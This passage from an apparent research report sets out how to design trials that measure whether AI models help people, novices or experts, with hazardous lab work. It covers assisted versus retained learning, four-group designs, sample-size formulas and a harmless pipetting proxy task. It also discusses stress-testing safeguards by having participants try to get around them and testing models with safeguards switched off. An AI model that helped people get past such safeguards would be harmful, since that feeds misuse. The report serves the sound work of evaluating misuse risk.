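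The order reverses if AI helps novices less. If it raised their chance of success only from 0.10 to 0.11 percent, it would add 0.01 expected successes, half as many as among experts. All these figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that experts are as likely as anyone else to want to cause harm. But it shows that answering the question requires an estimate of how much AI helps each group, not just the number of novices.

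Experts are probably the better group to test for an early warning, while novices are better for measuring how widely a capability has spread. Many people fall in between, such as those with a biology degree but little experience of the technique they need. The two laboratory studies in the previous section recruited people with little or no laboratory experience, so their results are weak evidence about AI's effect on experts. No study can recruit the people of greatest concern. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers rely instead on students, professionals and other substitutes, whose motives differ from an attacker's.

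### Which outcome fits which decision?

#### Releasing a model

A developer deciding whether to release a model should look first at assisted performance, because people will have access to the model once it is released. The relevant figure is how much better people do with the new model than with what they already have. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends judging increases in risk against an appropriate base case.

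The answer can depend on what the new model is compared with. It might add little for people who already have a good open-weight model, but a lot compared with an internet-only control. The comparison with existing models measures what the new model would add, and the internet-only comparison measures how much AI has raised the risk in total. If evaluators use only the first comparison, each release can look like a small step from the last while the total increase becomes large, which one researcher described to Paskov and colleagues as a "boiling frog" problem.

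Releasing open weights requires more caution. The developer has to assume that people will keep access to the model, can remove its safeguards and will get better at using it over the following years. A trial with safeguards switched off is a reasonable test for this case, though it may be too pessimistic for a closed model. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for uncertainty, which is especially sensible when the release can't be reversed.

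#### Adding safeguards

Safeguards on a closed model work partly by lowering q, the probability of access, so their value depends on the gap between Y(1,1) and Y(1,0). With the scores in the first example, each 10-point fall in q lowers the chance of success by 2.4 percentage points. Both outcomes matter because people who run into a safeguard must continue with what they have already learned.

Developers also need to know at which steps of a task people lose help. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that models could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. That could obstruct novices at a stage where mistakes are likely, but it would also obstruct students and legitimate researchers, and do little to stop an expert. The most direct way to test this safeguard would be to give people the model with it in place, encourage them to get around it, and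 measure how much they still achieve.

#### Withdrawing a model

Retained learning matters most when a developer considers withdrawing a model that people have already used. In the first example, withdrawal would reduce existing users' chance of success from 40 to 16 percent if they had no other AI. If half of them found an equally good replacement, the average would be 28 percent, still higher than if they had never used AI.

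Withdrawing the AI would achieve less if people had learned a lot from it. Suppose they succeeded 30 percent of the time after losing access, compared with 20 percent for people who had never had it. Half of the original 20-point increase would then remain, even if nobody found a replacement. The public misuse studies tested people only while they had AI, so a developer can't use them to estimate how much of the increase withdrawal would remove.

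## What tests capture each outcome?

Researchers can use the same task to measure assisted performance and retained learning, but each outcome needs its own test rules. The score on an assisted test depends heavily on which AI people get and how well they can use it. The score on an unassisted test depends on how long after practice people take it, how similar the task is to what they practiced, and whether they may bring notes.

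### What moves an assisted score

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria. The standard covers only what a report discloses, so a report on a badly designed test could still comply.

McCaslin and colleagues wrote the criteria for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a model answers alone. They also interviewed people who had run uplift studies and added preliminary advice on those studies, including what task to set. Giving participants a clear protocol tests whether AI helps with hands-on skill, while asking for a result with few instructions also tests whether they can choose a method. Many interviewees considered purely written tasks, such as planning an attack on paper,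 a highly dubious substitute for a realistic threat.

Several of the criteria concern elicitation, the steps evaluators take to get a model's best performance. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to identify the exact model version and estimate how its abilities differ from those of the public version. Uplift studies have a further problem because they take weeks, and a company can change its model during that time. Paskov and colleagues explain that the effect on the study depends on whether everyone in the AI group gets the new version at once. If they do, the comparison with the control group may still be fair, but it measures the effect of a changing system. If some people still have the old version, the AI group no longer receives a single treatment. A developer can prevent both problems by keeping a fixed version available until the study ends.

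Giving people several models may raise their scores, because they can check one against another. This design suits a study of what AI in general makes possible, but not a developer's test of one new model.

Tests with safeguards enabled estimate what people can get from the product as sold. Tests without safeguards approximate what someone could get after bypassing them, but do not always give an upper limit. In two of OpenAI's chemical and biological evaluations, a model with safeguards scored higher than the version without them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the extra training used to stop a model from refusing may also make it less capable.

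Participants often use AI less than researchers expect. Some don't realise that they can upload a photo of their experiment and ask what went wrong. Others rely on the AI so much that they forget to search the internet. Most interviewees therefore thought that a study measuring the most a model can contribute should train participants or recruit experienced users. Giving the control group the same training is safer, because a prompting course that uses biology examples may also teach some biology.

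The time limit can make the effect of AI look larger or smaller. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people with AI usually improved as they spent longer on a task, while people without it hardly did, so a shorter limit would probably have produced a smaller gap. But on a task that the control group can eventually solve, a longer limit would narrow the gap. Developers' reports often leave out the time limit. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that it was hard to tell from these reports whether participants had a day or a week, or even whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did a planning exercise.

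Participants' pay also matters, because a real attacker may be highly motivated. McCaslin and colleagues suggest an hourly rate with bonuses for reaching milestones, although bonuses also give the control group a reason to cheat.

The right settings depend on the question. This table suggests some for two common ones.

| Choice | What will typical users achieve with this product? | What could a determined person achieve? |
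|---|---|---|
| Model | The released version, fixed for the whole study | The same version, with any tools the person could add |
| Safeguards | On | Off, or on with time to get around them |
| Training in AI use | No more than typical users have | Enough to make people skilled users |
| Time | As long as people usually spend | As long as the threat scenario allows |
| Pay | A flat rate | A flat rate and bonuses for results |

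### Scoring the product or the person

An assisted test of misuse risk should usually score the finished product, since that is what could cause harm. The score must still reflect what researchers intend to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores by making text longer or more fluent, without improving people's ability in the subject.

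Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer physical measurements, such as how cloudy a bacterial culture is or how long a step took, to an observer's note that the yield was high. Essays and plans need human or automated graders, who should apply the same criteria to both groups' work without knowing which group produced it. McCaslin and colleagues want evaluators to state which scores would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test.

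A person's own contribution is hard to work out from the finished product, even by subtracting the score the model gets alone. On some of Zhang and colleagues' biology tests, a model alone did better than people with AI, which would make the human contribution negative. That suggests people used the model badly, but it doesn't measure what they knew. Chat logs can show whether someone questioned an answer or just copied it, but researchers have to test people without AI to find out what they can do themselves.

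### When a test is too hard or too easy

A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that almost everyone fails, and a ceiling effect when it is so easy that almost everyone succeeds. Either can hide a real difference. Suppose AI causes a 17 percent learning penalty, as in the Turkish trial. If the control group scores 60 out of 100, the AI group scores about 50, and the gap is visible. If the control group scores 6, close to the control group's success rate on Hong and colleagues' core laboratory tasks, the AI group scores about 5, and the gap is hard to detect.

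The best level of difficulty differs between the two outcomes. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because AI can't raise the success rate much if most people would succeed anyway. Such tasks suit an assisted test, where researchers are looking for an increase, but not an unassisted test, because the AI group can't score much lower than a control group that scores near zero. A task that about half the control group can complete leaves room for the AI group to do better or worse.

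Romero-Severson and colleagues found their task too easy, although this may be partly because staff helped people who were stuck. They suggest making such tasks harder with time limits, missing materials or mislabelled samples.

If a task is too hard, researchers can split it into stages and let people attempt each one even if they failed the one before. For example, someone whose bacteria died on the first day could start the second day with a healthy plate prepared by staff. Researchers then get a score for each stage instead of a single failure, and can see where people got stuck.

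### Kinds of unassisted test

Most unassisted tests combine several of the features in this table. A hands-on test, for example, can be immediate or delayed and can use the practised task or a new one.

| Test | What a good score shows | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | People can do the task straight after practice | Whether the ability lasts |
| Delayed | The ability has lasted for days or weeks | What people learned and then forgot |
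| Same task | They can repeat what they practised | Whether they could adapt it |
| Transfer task | They can use what they learned on something new | Learning too narrow to carry over |
| Recall | They remember facts or steps | Whether they can carry out the steps |
| Hands-on demonstration | They can carry out the task | Whether they understand why it works |
| Planted errors | They can recognise a mistake | Whether they could do the work correctly themselves |
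| Relearning | Earlier practice helps them regain the skill | How well they do before any new practice |

#### Delay and transfer

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists loss of skill and over-reliance among the harms researchers should look for. An immediate test could miss these harms because, as the paper notes, they may appear only after long use or once the tool is gone.

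Taking an immediate test can also affect scores on a delayed one, because recalling material helps people remember it. If researchers ask the same questions a week later, they partly measure how well people remember the first test. New questions, like those in the Middlebury trial, reduce this problem.

Researchers should choose a transfer task before they see any results, so that they can't pick one that favours their conclusion. They should also consider how much the task differs from what participants practised. After practice with water, measuring out a different volume is a small change, while handling a thick liquid such as glycerol requires a different technique. If both groups fail the less familiar task, researchers can tell little from it about whether AI affected learning.

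#### Recall and hands-on demonstration

A written quiz is easy to run, but people may be able to describe a procedure that they can't perform. Practical tests are feasible even with large groups. In *Evaluating the impact of a laboratory teaching innovation*, Omorotionmwan, Rayment and colleagues (2026) describe a test of pipetting and dilution that all first-year bioscience students at Nottingham Trent University in Britain must pass. Observers watch the students work and pass or fail each one. The three year groups in the study had between 329 and 466 students each.

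A pass/fail test doesn't distinguish someone who barely succeeds from an expert. In *A Laboratory Module for Physical Chemistry and Analytical Chemistry*, instructors used a finer scale, rating students' use of a micropipette from 1 to 5. Such ratings depend on the observer, so it helps to also measure how much liquid the student dispenses.

*The Challenge of Teaching Essential Immunology Laboratory Skills to Undergraduates* describes a course whose teachers decided not to grade pipetting because some students were holding a pipette for the first time. This reason is weaker in a trial, where the score doesn't affect anyone's grade. The teachers also noted that students usually need several attempts, with less and less supervision, before they can work independently. A trial should therefore require several successes, since a single one may be luck.

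#### Planted errors

Researchers can also give participants a set of protocols or AI answers, some with deliberate mistakes, and ask which are wrong. This tests whether participants could reject bad advice from an AI.

The set must include correct items. Suppose five of ten protocols contain an error. Someone who calls all ten wrong catches every error but also rejects every correct protocol. Subtracting the percentage of correct protocols rejected from the percentage of errors caught correctly gives this person a score of 100 − 100 = 0.

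People taking the test know there are mistakes to find, so they may look more careful than they are in ordinary work, where they might never think to check.

#### Savings

People who have forgotten a skill may still relearn it faster than a beginner would learn it. Psychologists call this advantage "savings". Measuring it can detect learning that an ordinary delayed test misses, including the storage strength that Bjork and Bjork describe.

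The traditional calculation compares how much practice people need to relearn something with how much they needed the first time. In an AI trial, this could mislead. Someone who needed five attempts with AI and later needed five without it would appear to have saved nothing, even if a beginner without AI would need ten. A better comparison is with beginners who also work without AI:

savings = (beginners' attempts − relearners' attempts) ÷ beginners' attempts

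Suppose beginners need ten attempts to reach a set standard. A month after practice, people who practised without AI need four attempts, and people who practised with it need six. Their savings, meaning the percentage reduction in attempts compared with beginners, are 60 and 40 percent respectively, so both groups retained some learning but the AI group retained less.

Savings in relearning also matter for misuse risk. If someone fails a test a month after a model is withdrawn but could regain the skill in an afternoon, withdrawing the model does little to stop them. However, measuring savings takes more time and materials than a single test, and people who learn quickly in general will also relearn quickly.

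### Should people have their notes and saved answers?

An unassisted test of retained learning should exclude notes and saved AI answers, because someone can save a protocol without learning it. A test that allows them better indicates what people could still do after a developer withdraws a model. Both tests count as t = 0 in Y(p,t), so researchers need to state which one they used.

Tests with and without notes can give opposite results. Suppose the AI group scores 40 without notes and 65 with them, while the control group scores 50 and 60. The AI group has a learning penalty of 10 points without notes but an advantage of 5 points with them. A teacher would probably care more about the penalty, and a developer considering withdrawal would probably care more about the advantage.

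Researchers can give the tests with and without notes on the same day if the one without notes comes first, since reading notes refreshes people's memory. During practice, all participants should be free to save whatever they like, including web pages in the control group. They should not know whether a later test will allow what they saved, because people who expect to have notes may make less effort to remember. Researchers should also copy the saved material when practice ends, so that nobody can add to it before a delayed test.

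Saved answers don't cover new problems, so a test that allows notes should include at least one fault that people are unlikely to have saved an answer for, such as a leaking pipette.

### Why not ask people what they learned?

Asking people how much they learned is simple, but they often misjudge it, especially when the work felt easy. Those who answer may also not be typical of the group. Omorotionmwan and colleagues studied a kit that let students at Nottingham Trent practise laboratory skills at home. Only 62 of the 420 students in one year group and 28 of the 329 in another answered the survey about the kit, whereas the pipetting test was compulsory.

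Self-reports are sometimes accurate. The Middlebury students who had used AI guessed its effect on their scores fairly well, but Contractor and Reyes knew this only because they had also tested the students. Self-reports are more useful as predictions. If people guess their score just before an unassisted test, researchers can see whether AI has made them overconfident. Overconfidence might lead them to stop checking their work.

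### An example: measuring out 100 microlitres

Pipetting water is harmless, and it is easy to score by weighing the water, because 100 microlitres weighs almost exactly 100 milligrams. A micropipette has a button with two stops. The user presses it to the first stop, puts the tip in the liquid and releases the button to draw the liquid up. The user then presses the button to the second stop to push all the liquid out.

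*Comparison of six different methods to calculate cell densities* describes a standard check in which someone weighs ten separate 100-microlitre samples. *Automation of a Nile red staining assay enables high throughput quantification* also uses ten repeats, and distinguishes consistent errors, which affect accuracy, from random variation, which affects precision. Researchers can use the same method to score people. For *Application-Specific Measurement Uncertainty Software for Measuring Enrofloxacin Residue in Aquatic Products*, 20 technicians each measured out ten samples of 100 microlitres and ten of 1,000, and the researchers calculated each technician's variation.

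The cell-density study used the manufacturer's standard, which counts a pipette as well calibrated if its samples have the expected weight and vary by no more than 2 percent. This standard would probably be too strict as a pass mark for beginners and cause a floor effect. Staff should still use it to check the pipettes beforehand, so that faulty equipment doesn't lower anyone's score.

For the assisted test, beginners could have a pipette, water and 30 minutes with one unchanging version of a chatbot that accepts photos. They practise as they like, then measure out ten samples. Staff weigh the samples out of the participants' sight, because seeing the weights would teach them during the test. A week later, they measure out ten more samples without AI or notes, and then another ten with their own notes. This scoring sheet shows invented results for one person.

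| Measure | With AI | A week later, no AI or notes | A week later, own notes but no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight (target 100 mg) | 99 mg | 93 mg | 97 mg |
| Average error | −1% | −7% | −3% |
| Variation (standard deviation ÷ average) | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Samples within 5% of target | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Steps performed correctly | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Times staff helped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

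The notes reduced this person's average error by more than half but hardly changed the variation. One explanation is that the person had forgotten to press to the second stop, which leaves liquid in the tip. A line of notes can correct that mistake, but measuring consistently takes practice. Some of the improvement could also come from having just measured out ten samples.

The fall from ten good samples to four is not in itself a learning penalty, because people also forget what they practised without AI.

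Staff could then test transfer by asking for a tenfold dilution, and error detection by showing short videos of people pipetting, some of them incorrectly. Relearning should come last because it requires feedback. Participants would see the weight of each sample and continue until, for example, eight of their last ten were within 5 percent of the target. The number of samples they needed would give the savings score.

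Weighing samples also provides more information than recording only whether people passed. In Hong and colleagues' trial, similar shares of the two groups passed the liquid-measuring task, but the pass rates don't show whether the people who passed in one group measured more accurately than those who passed in the other.

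## How should a trial be arranged to measure both?

Researchers can measure both outcomes by randomising access to AI twice, once for practice (p) and once for the test (t). This produces four groups, one for each combination of p and t in Y(p,t). A two-group trial costs less and can still measure the retained effect, as long as every participant who started takes the unassisted test.

### Randomising twice

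The full design has four steps:

1. Everyone takes a short test without AI. Researchers then randomly assign half of them to practise with AI and half to practise without it.
2. Both groups practise under conditions that are otherwise the same.
3. When practice ends, researchers randomly divide each group in half again. One half will have AI in the test and the other won't.
4. All four groups take the same test, and graders score it without knowing who belonged to which group.

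Participants shouldn't learn whether they'll have AI in the test until practice ends, because those who expect to have it may make less effort to remember. Making this second draw after practice also prevents dropout during practice from creating differences between the groups tested with and without AI, though dropout can still bias comparisons between the two kinds of practice.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, used such a design with 336 medical trainees in China who were learning to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. After an hour's lecture, the trainees attended a 25-minute video workshop on ten real cases. For half of them, the video also showed an AI system's outline and measurements of each suspicious growth and its estimate of the chance of cancer. Everyone then classified 30 new scans as benign or malignant, and half of each workshop group had the AI's help.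 This table shows the average accuracy of the four groups of 84 trainees.

| | No AI with the new scans | AI with the new scans |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the workshop | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| AI in the workshop | 71.0% | 81.3% |

The four averages allow six comparisons:

| Comparison | What it estimates | Result, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | The retained effect | 3.2 |
| Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | The assisted effect | 13.5 |
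| Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | The effect of handing the tool to people who practised without it | 7.7 |
| Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) | What the tool adds for people who practised with it | 10.3 |
| Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | What practising with AI adds when everyone has it at the test | 5.8 |
| [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] − [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] | The interaction: how much more practice with AI helps when people also have AI at the test | 2.6 |

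An ordinary uplift study would have found only the 13.5-point gain. The other groups show that about a quarter of it, 3.2 points, was extra learning that people could use alone. This retained effect is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.2 to 6.3 points. The interaction is even more uncertain and could be due to chance, since the standard errors imply a margin of about 3.3 points either way.

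The AI in this trial annotated examples for trainees to study, which is closer to providing worked examples than to doing the exercise for them, as a chatbot might. That may be why it helped them learn. The trainees went from the workshop to the new scans, so the result doesn't show what they would have remembered weeks later.

#### Why the average effect of practice can mislead

A factorial trial randomises two factors at once. Researchers often average the effect of one factor over both levels of the other, which gives a more precise estimate because it uses everyone's data. The historical review *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) traces a long debate about this practice. The statistician Jerzy Neyman concluded that factorial experiments work "very well if the interactions are non-existent", while Frank Yates argued that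 only a factorial experiment can reveal an interaction.

Researchers should report the retained effect using only the groups tested without AI, even though these contain only half the participants. Averaging it with the effect on assisted scores would be a mistake. In the invented scores from the first section, practice with AI lowered unassisted scores by 8 points and raised assisted scores by 5, so the average effect is −1.5, which suggests that practising with AI hardly matters.

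### Two cheaper designs

The cheapest way to measure both is to add an unassisted test to a trial that already compares people with and without AI. The trial's original outcome estimates AI's effect on assisted performance, and the added test estimates its effect on retained learning.

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial could have included such a test in its last week. It already had a suitable task, in which participants prepared 15 dilutions of a dye and a machine measured the dilutions' accuracy and consistency. If all 153 people had repeated this task with their devices switched off, the trial would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. Harder skills, such as choosing the right pieces of DNA, would need separate tests because a pipetting test would measure little of them.

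This design doesn't measure Y(0,1), the outcome when someone who learned without AI receives it later. A developer might want to know this outcome for people already trained in a field.

The other option is to give everyone two tests after practice, the first without AI and the second with it, so that two groups fill all four cells. The unassisted test has to come first because people could learn from the AI during an assisted one. The tests need different questions of equal difficulty, and researchers should randomise which set each person gets first.

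Everyone takes the assisted test second, so they may be warmed up or tired by then. This should affect both practice groups about equally, so comparisons between the groups on the same test are still fair. But the assisted effect is the difference between the AI group's score on the second test and the control group's score on the first. If warming up alone adds 3 points, the design overstates the assisted effect by 3 points. A small extra group that practises and takes both tests without AI would show how large this error is.

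| Design | Groups | Retained effect | Assisted effect | Effect of handing over the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise twice | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add an unassisted test to an existing trial | 2 | Yes | Yes, on the original task | No |
| Unassisted test, then assisted test | 2 | Yes | Yes, mixed with the effect of test order | Yes, mixed with the effect of test order |

For most misuse studies, adding an unassisted test is probably the best value, because the expensive part is recruiting and supervising people for the practice phase, which is already in those studies' budgets.

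#### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

Testing the same people before and after they use AI would be cheaper still, but it can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. They scored higher with AI than they did alone afterwards. But people who never asked for help also improved substantially from the first solo phase to the second, so a rise in an AI user's score could come from practice.

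The study also randomised the cost of asking the AI for help. If people ask less when help costs more, and asking affects learning, the groups' later unaided scores should differ. Varying the cost could suit workplaces or schools where researchers can't withhold AI. Such a trial would need more people, because its groups would differ less in their use of AI than groups with and without access.

### Testing everyone who started

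A trial should give the unassisted test to all participants, including those who did not complete the assisted task. AI affects who completes the task, so if only those who completed it took the test, the groups would no longer be comparable.

Suppose each group has 50 strong participants and 50 weak ones. Without AI, only the strong ones complete the task, and with AI everyone does. On a later unassisted test, strong participants score 70 and weak ones 30 in both groups, so AI had no effect on learning. But among only the people who completed the task, the average score is 70 in the control group and 50 in the AI group, so AI appears to have reduced learning by 20 points.

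Liu and colleagues had a similar problem until they based exclusions on a pretest, which everyone took before AI could affect their scores.

Researchers can still report how many of the people who succeeded could repeat the task alone. If 60 percent of those who grew cells with AI could do it again without AI, that would be useful to a developer considering withdrawing the AI. But the figure would describe only those people, and comparing it with the same figure for the control group would not show the effect of AI.

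### Equal time or equal numbers of tasks

People using AI often work faster, so researchers have to decide whether the groups should practise for the same time or do the same number of tasks. Suppose a problem takes four minutes with AI and six without it. In an hour, each participant would do 15 problems in the AI group and 10 in the control group. If everyone did 10 problems, the AI group would finish after 40 minutes.

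Giving each group the same amount of time shows what happens when people spend the time AI saves them on more practice. The Middlebury trial came close to this. Giving each group the same number of tasks shows what happens when people stop once the work is done, as with homework. This may be the more realistic choice for students, since *Faster Completion, Less Learning* linked AI to shorter study time. The same tool could produce a learning gain under one design and a penalty under the other, and both results would be correct.

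Someone planning an attack would probably stop when the task was done, however long it took. A misuse trial could therefore let people practise until they succeed, up to a time limit, and then test everyone. Researchers should record time and attempts but not adjust the main result for either. AI affects how long people practise, so adjusting for that would remove part of its effect.

### AI use at home and missing participants

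A delayed test gives participants days or weeks to use AI at home. If people in the control group practise with it, the two groups become more alike. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues to expect more cheating than in a drug trial, where people in the control group probably can't get the drug.

If AI lowers learning scores by 8 points, and a fifth of the control group secretly practises with AI and is affected equally, the measured gap shrinks to 6.4 points. The trial would then need about 56 percent more people to have the same chance of detecting the gap.

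Restricted laptops can enforce the rules on AI use in the laboratory but not at home. The interviewed researchers also suggested rewarding people for compliance and letting them admit to using AI after the study without a penalty. Excluding those who confess, as some would do, could bias the result, because people who cheat may be the ones who were struggling. It is safer to keep them in the main analysis and report a second analysis that takes their AI use into account.

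People may also fail to return for the delayed test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of a trial in which the control participants who find the tasks hardest drop out. The remaining control group is then too skilled, so the trial understates any benefit from AI and exaggerates any learning penalty. (The guidelines describe this as inflating the effect of AI, which is true only if the effect is harmful.)

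Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not having completed the task. This makes sense for assisted performance, since someone who stops working has no product, but less sense for retained learning, because a person who misses the test may know as much as anyone who took it.

One way to judge how much missing participants could change the result is to calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose each group has 100 people and 80 return for the later test. In the AI group 40 pass (50 percent of those who return), and in the control group 48 pass (60 percent). If everyone missing from the AI group would have passed and everyone missing from the control group would have failed, the rates for the full groups would be 60 and 48 percent. Under the opposite assumption, they would be 40 and 68 percent. The effect of AI could therefore range from a gain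 of 12 points to a loss of 28. These extremes are unlikely, but they show why paying people to return may be more useful than recruiting extra participants.

### How many people does a trial need?

The required sample size depends on the smallest effect researchers want to detect and how often they are willing to miss it. The calculations below use 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it exists, and a two-sided 5 percent significance level. The corresponding standard normal values are 0.84 and 1.96.

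For a pass/fail outcome with success rates a and b, the number of people in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²

In Hong and colleagues' trial, 6.6 percent of the control group completed the core tasks. To detect a doubling to 13.2 percent:

n = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 320

For a graded score, let d be the difference in standard deviations. The formula becomes:

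n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

A difference of 0.3 standard deviations requires 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.09, or about 175 people per group. This table compares several cases.

| Effect to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Completion doubles from 18.8% to 37.6% | 86 |
| Completion doubles from 6.6% to 13.2% | 320 |
| Completion halves from 6.6% to 3.3% | 675 |
| Completion falls by 17 percent, from 6.6% to 5.5% | 7,100 |
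| Graded score differs by 0.3 standard deviations | 175 |
| Graded score differs by 0.2 standard deviations | 395 |

The first row uses the completion rate that Hong and colleagues expected in their control group. They had planned for about 75 people per group, which would give a one-sided test a 90 percent chance of detecting the rise they expected. Subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted completion rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it, which were closer to the actual rates but still too high. A larger pilot might have shown that the expected completion rate was too high.

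The floor effect is why a trial needs so many participants to detect a 17 percent fall like the one in the Turkish trial. Researchers should therefore measure retained learning with a graded score or an easier task.

#### Is 0.3 standard deviations realistic?

An effect of 0.3 standard deviations is fairly large for retained learning. Contractor and Reyes put the penalty from the plain chatbot in Turkey at 0.19, which would take about 435 people per group to detect. The average gain of 0.18 in their review would take about 485 per group. A trial with 175 people per group could easily miss either effect.

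A good pretest reduces the number of participants a trial needs, because researchers can adjust for how able people were at the start. If pretest and final scores have a correlation of r, the required number falls to 1 − r² times the original. With a correlation of 0.6, a trial that needed 175 people per group would need 112.

Randomising whole classes requires a larger sample, because students in the same class tend to have similar scores. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 20 students per class and 5 percent of the variation between classes, the trial would need about 340 people per group instead of 175.

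#### Why an interaction takes four times as many

The retained effect is the difference between two group averages, so its variance is 2σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of people in each group. The interaction combines four averages, so its variance is 4σ²/n. Estimating it with the same precision takes groups twice as large, and four of them instead of two. Detecting a retained effect of 0.3 standard deviations therefore takes about 350 people in total, while detecting an interaction of the same size takes about 350 in each of four groups, or 1,400 in total.

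If the interaction is half as large, the total rises to about 5,600. The lung cancer trial by He and colleagues would have needed roughly 280 people per group, instead of 84, for an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction of 2.6 points.

Giving everyone both tests is much more efficient for this purpose, because each person's assisted score can be compared with their own unassisted score. If the two scores correlate at 0.5, about 350 people in total are enough to detect an interaction of 0.3. Any warming-up effect also cancels out if it is the same in both practice groups.

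Most misuse studies don't need a precise estimate of the interaction, which shows whether practising with AI matters more when people still have it. Decisions about releasing or withdrawing a model depend mainly on the assisted and retained effects. Randomising twice, with 175 people in each of the four groups (700 in total), is enough to detect a difference of 0.3 in either effect.

### What the 2026 guidelines recommend

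*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to choose one primary outcome before the trial begins, to match it to the decision the trial will inform, and not to change it after seeing the data. The primary outcome can combine several measures if researchers justify the weights in advance.

Combining assisted performance and retained learning into one outcome would be unwise, because a gain in one could cancel a loss in the other. A trial about a release decision could make the assisted effect primary and the retained effect secondary, and a trial about withdrawing the assistance could do the reverse. If both matter equally, researchers could depart from the guidelines and name two primary outcomes, testing each at the 2.5 percent level to limit false positives. They would then need about 212 people per group, instead of 175, to detect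 a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in either outcome.

The guidelines recommend a stricter threshold for statistical significance than most trials use: 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, with a possible exception for direct replications and very large preregistered trials. This raises the required sample from 175 people per group to about 296, and the sample needed to detect a doubling of completion from 320 to about 540. The guidelines also recommend planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when researchers have no better estimate. For retained learning, results from existing trials suggest planning for a smaller effect.

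The guidelines state that a well-run trial does not show that an effect will last beyond the study period. They suggest that every claim specify the population, task, comparison and period studied. But they set no minimum delay for a follow-up test, so a trial could comply with them and still measure only what people can do on the same day.

The framework is new, and nobody has yet tested whether following it produces better studies. Its advice on primary outcomes is long-established practice in medicine. The threshold of 0.005 is more debatable, because a stricter threshold makes a trial of the same size more likely to miss a real increase in risk.

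#### When losing skill is a harm

Under the guidelines, researchers should measure harms such as skill loss in both groups and discuss them with the main results. This is clearly right for a trial with students or doctors. In a misuse study, skill loss could mean slightly less risk to the public, because people would be less capable if they lost the AI. It would still harm the participants, many of whom may be students who want to work in a laboratory.

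Researchers should report the effect on participants separately from its implications for risk. They could also offer a lesson afterwards to anyone who fell behind, if the skill is harmless.

### Harmless tasks and hazardous skills

A trial of retained learning can leave participants with the skill it tests. Practising for an assisted test can also do this, but a trial with a delayed test depends on participants keeping what they learned, and may give them more practice. If the skill were hazardous, the trial could create some of the risk it was meant to measure.

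The usual solution is a proxy task, which is harmless but requires similar skills. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial used a virus that doesn't cause disease, a safe laboratory strain of bacteria and an unrelated piece of RNA. The tasks were also disconnected, so nobody carried out one continuous procedure. An ethics board approved the protocol. A separate group of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design, considered the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication.

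Even harmless tasks teach techniques that have harmful uses. But many biology students learn them in ordinary courses, so a trial with 150 people adds little to the number who know them. The risk would be harder to justify if a task taught a rare technique or the one step that most attackers would fail at. In those cases, researchers could split the task into parts that are each harmless, or test whether people recognise errors in a related but safe procedure.

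A safer proxy task may bear less resemblance to the real threat. One cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on other routes. The same researcher suggested asking experts before the trial how good the proxy is and recording what they think each possible result would imply. This would make it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result by blaming the task.

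#### Consent, access and publication

Researchers may want the delayed test to be a surprise so that participants don't study for it. They can still tell participants at the start that the study includes later sessions and that practising with AI might affect what they learn. Under the guidelines, an ethics board must approve any deception, and researchers must explain it to participants afterwards.

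Misuse studies are a poor fit for another of the guidelines' suggestions, which is to offer the AI to the control group after the trial so that everyone can benefit. If the trial used a model without its usual safeguards, this would give more people dangerous access. Researchers could offer the ordinary public version or extra pay instead.

The guidelines also call for public data, materials and prompts so that others can check the work, but in a misuse study, a list of the AI instructions that novices remembered best could help an attacker. Researchers could publish the design, the sample sizes and each group's scores, and let vetted reviewers examine the rest under secure conditions. Outsiders would have to rely on those reviewers for some details, but they could still see whether the researchers tested everyone they had randomised.
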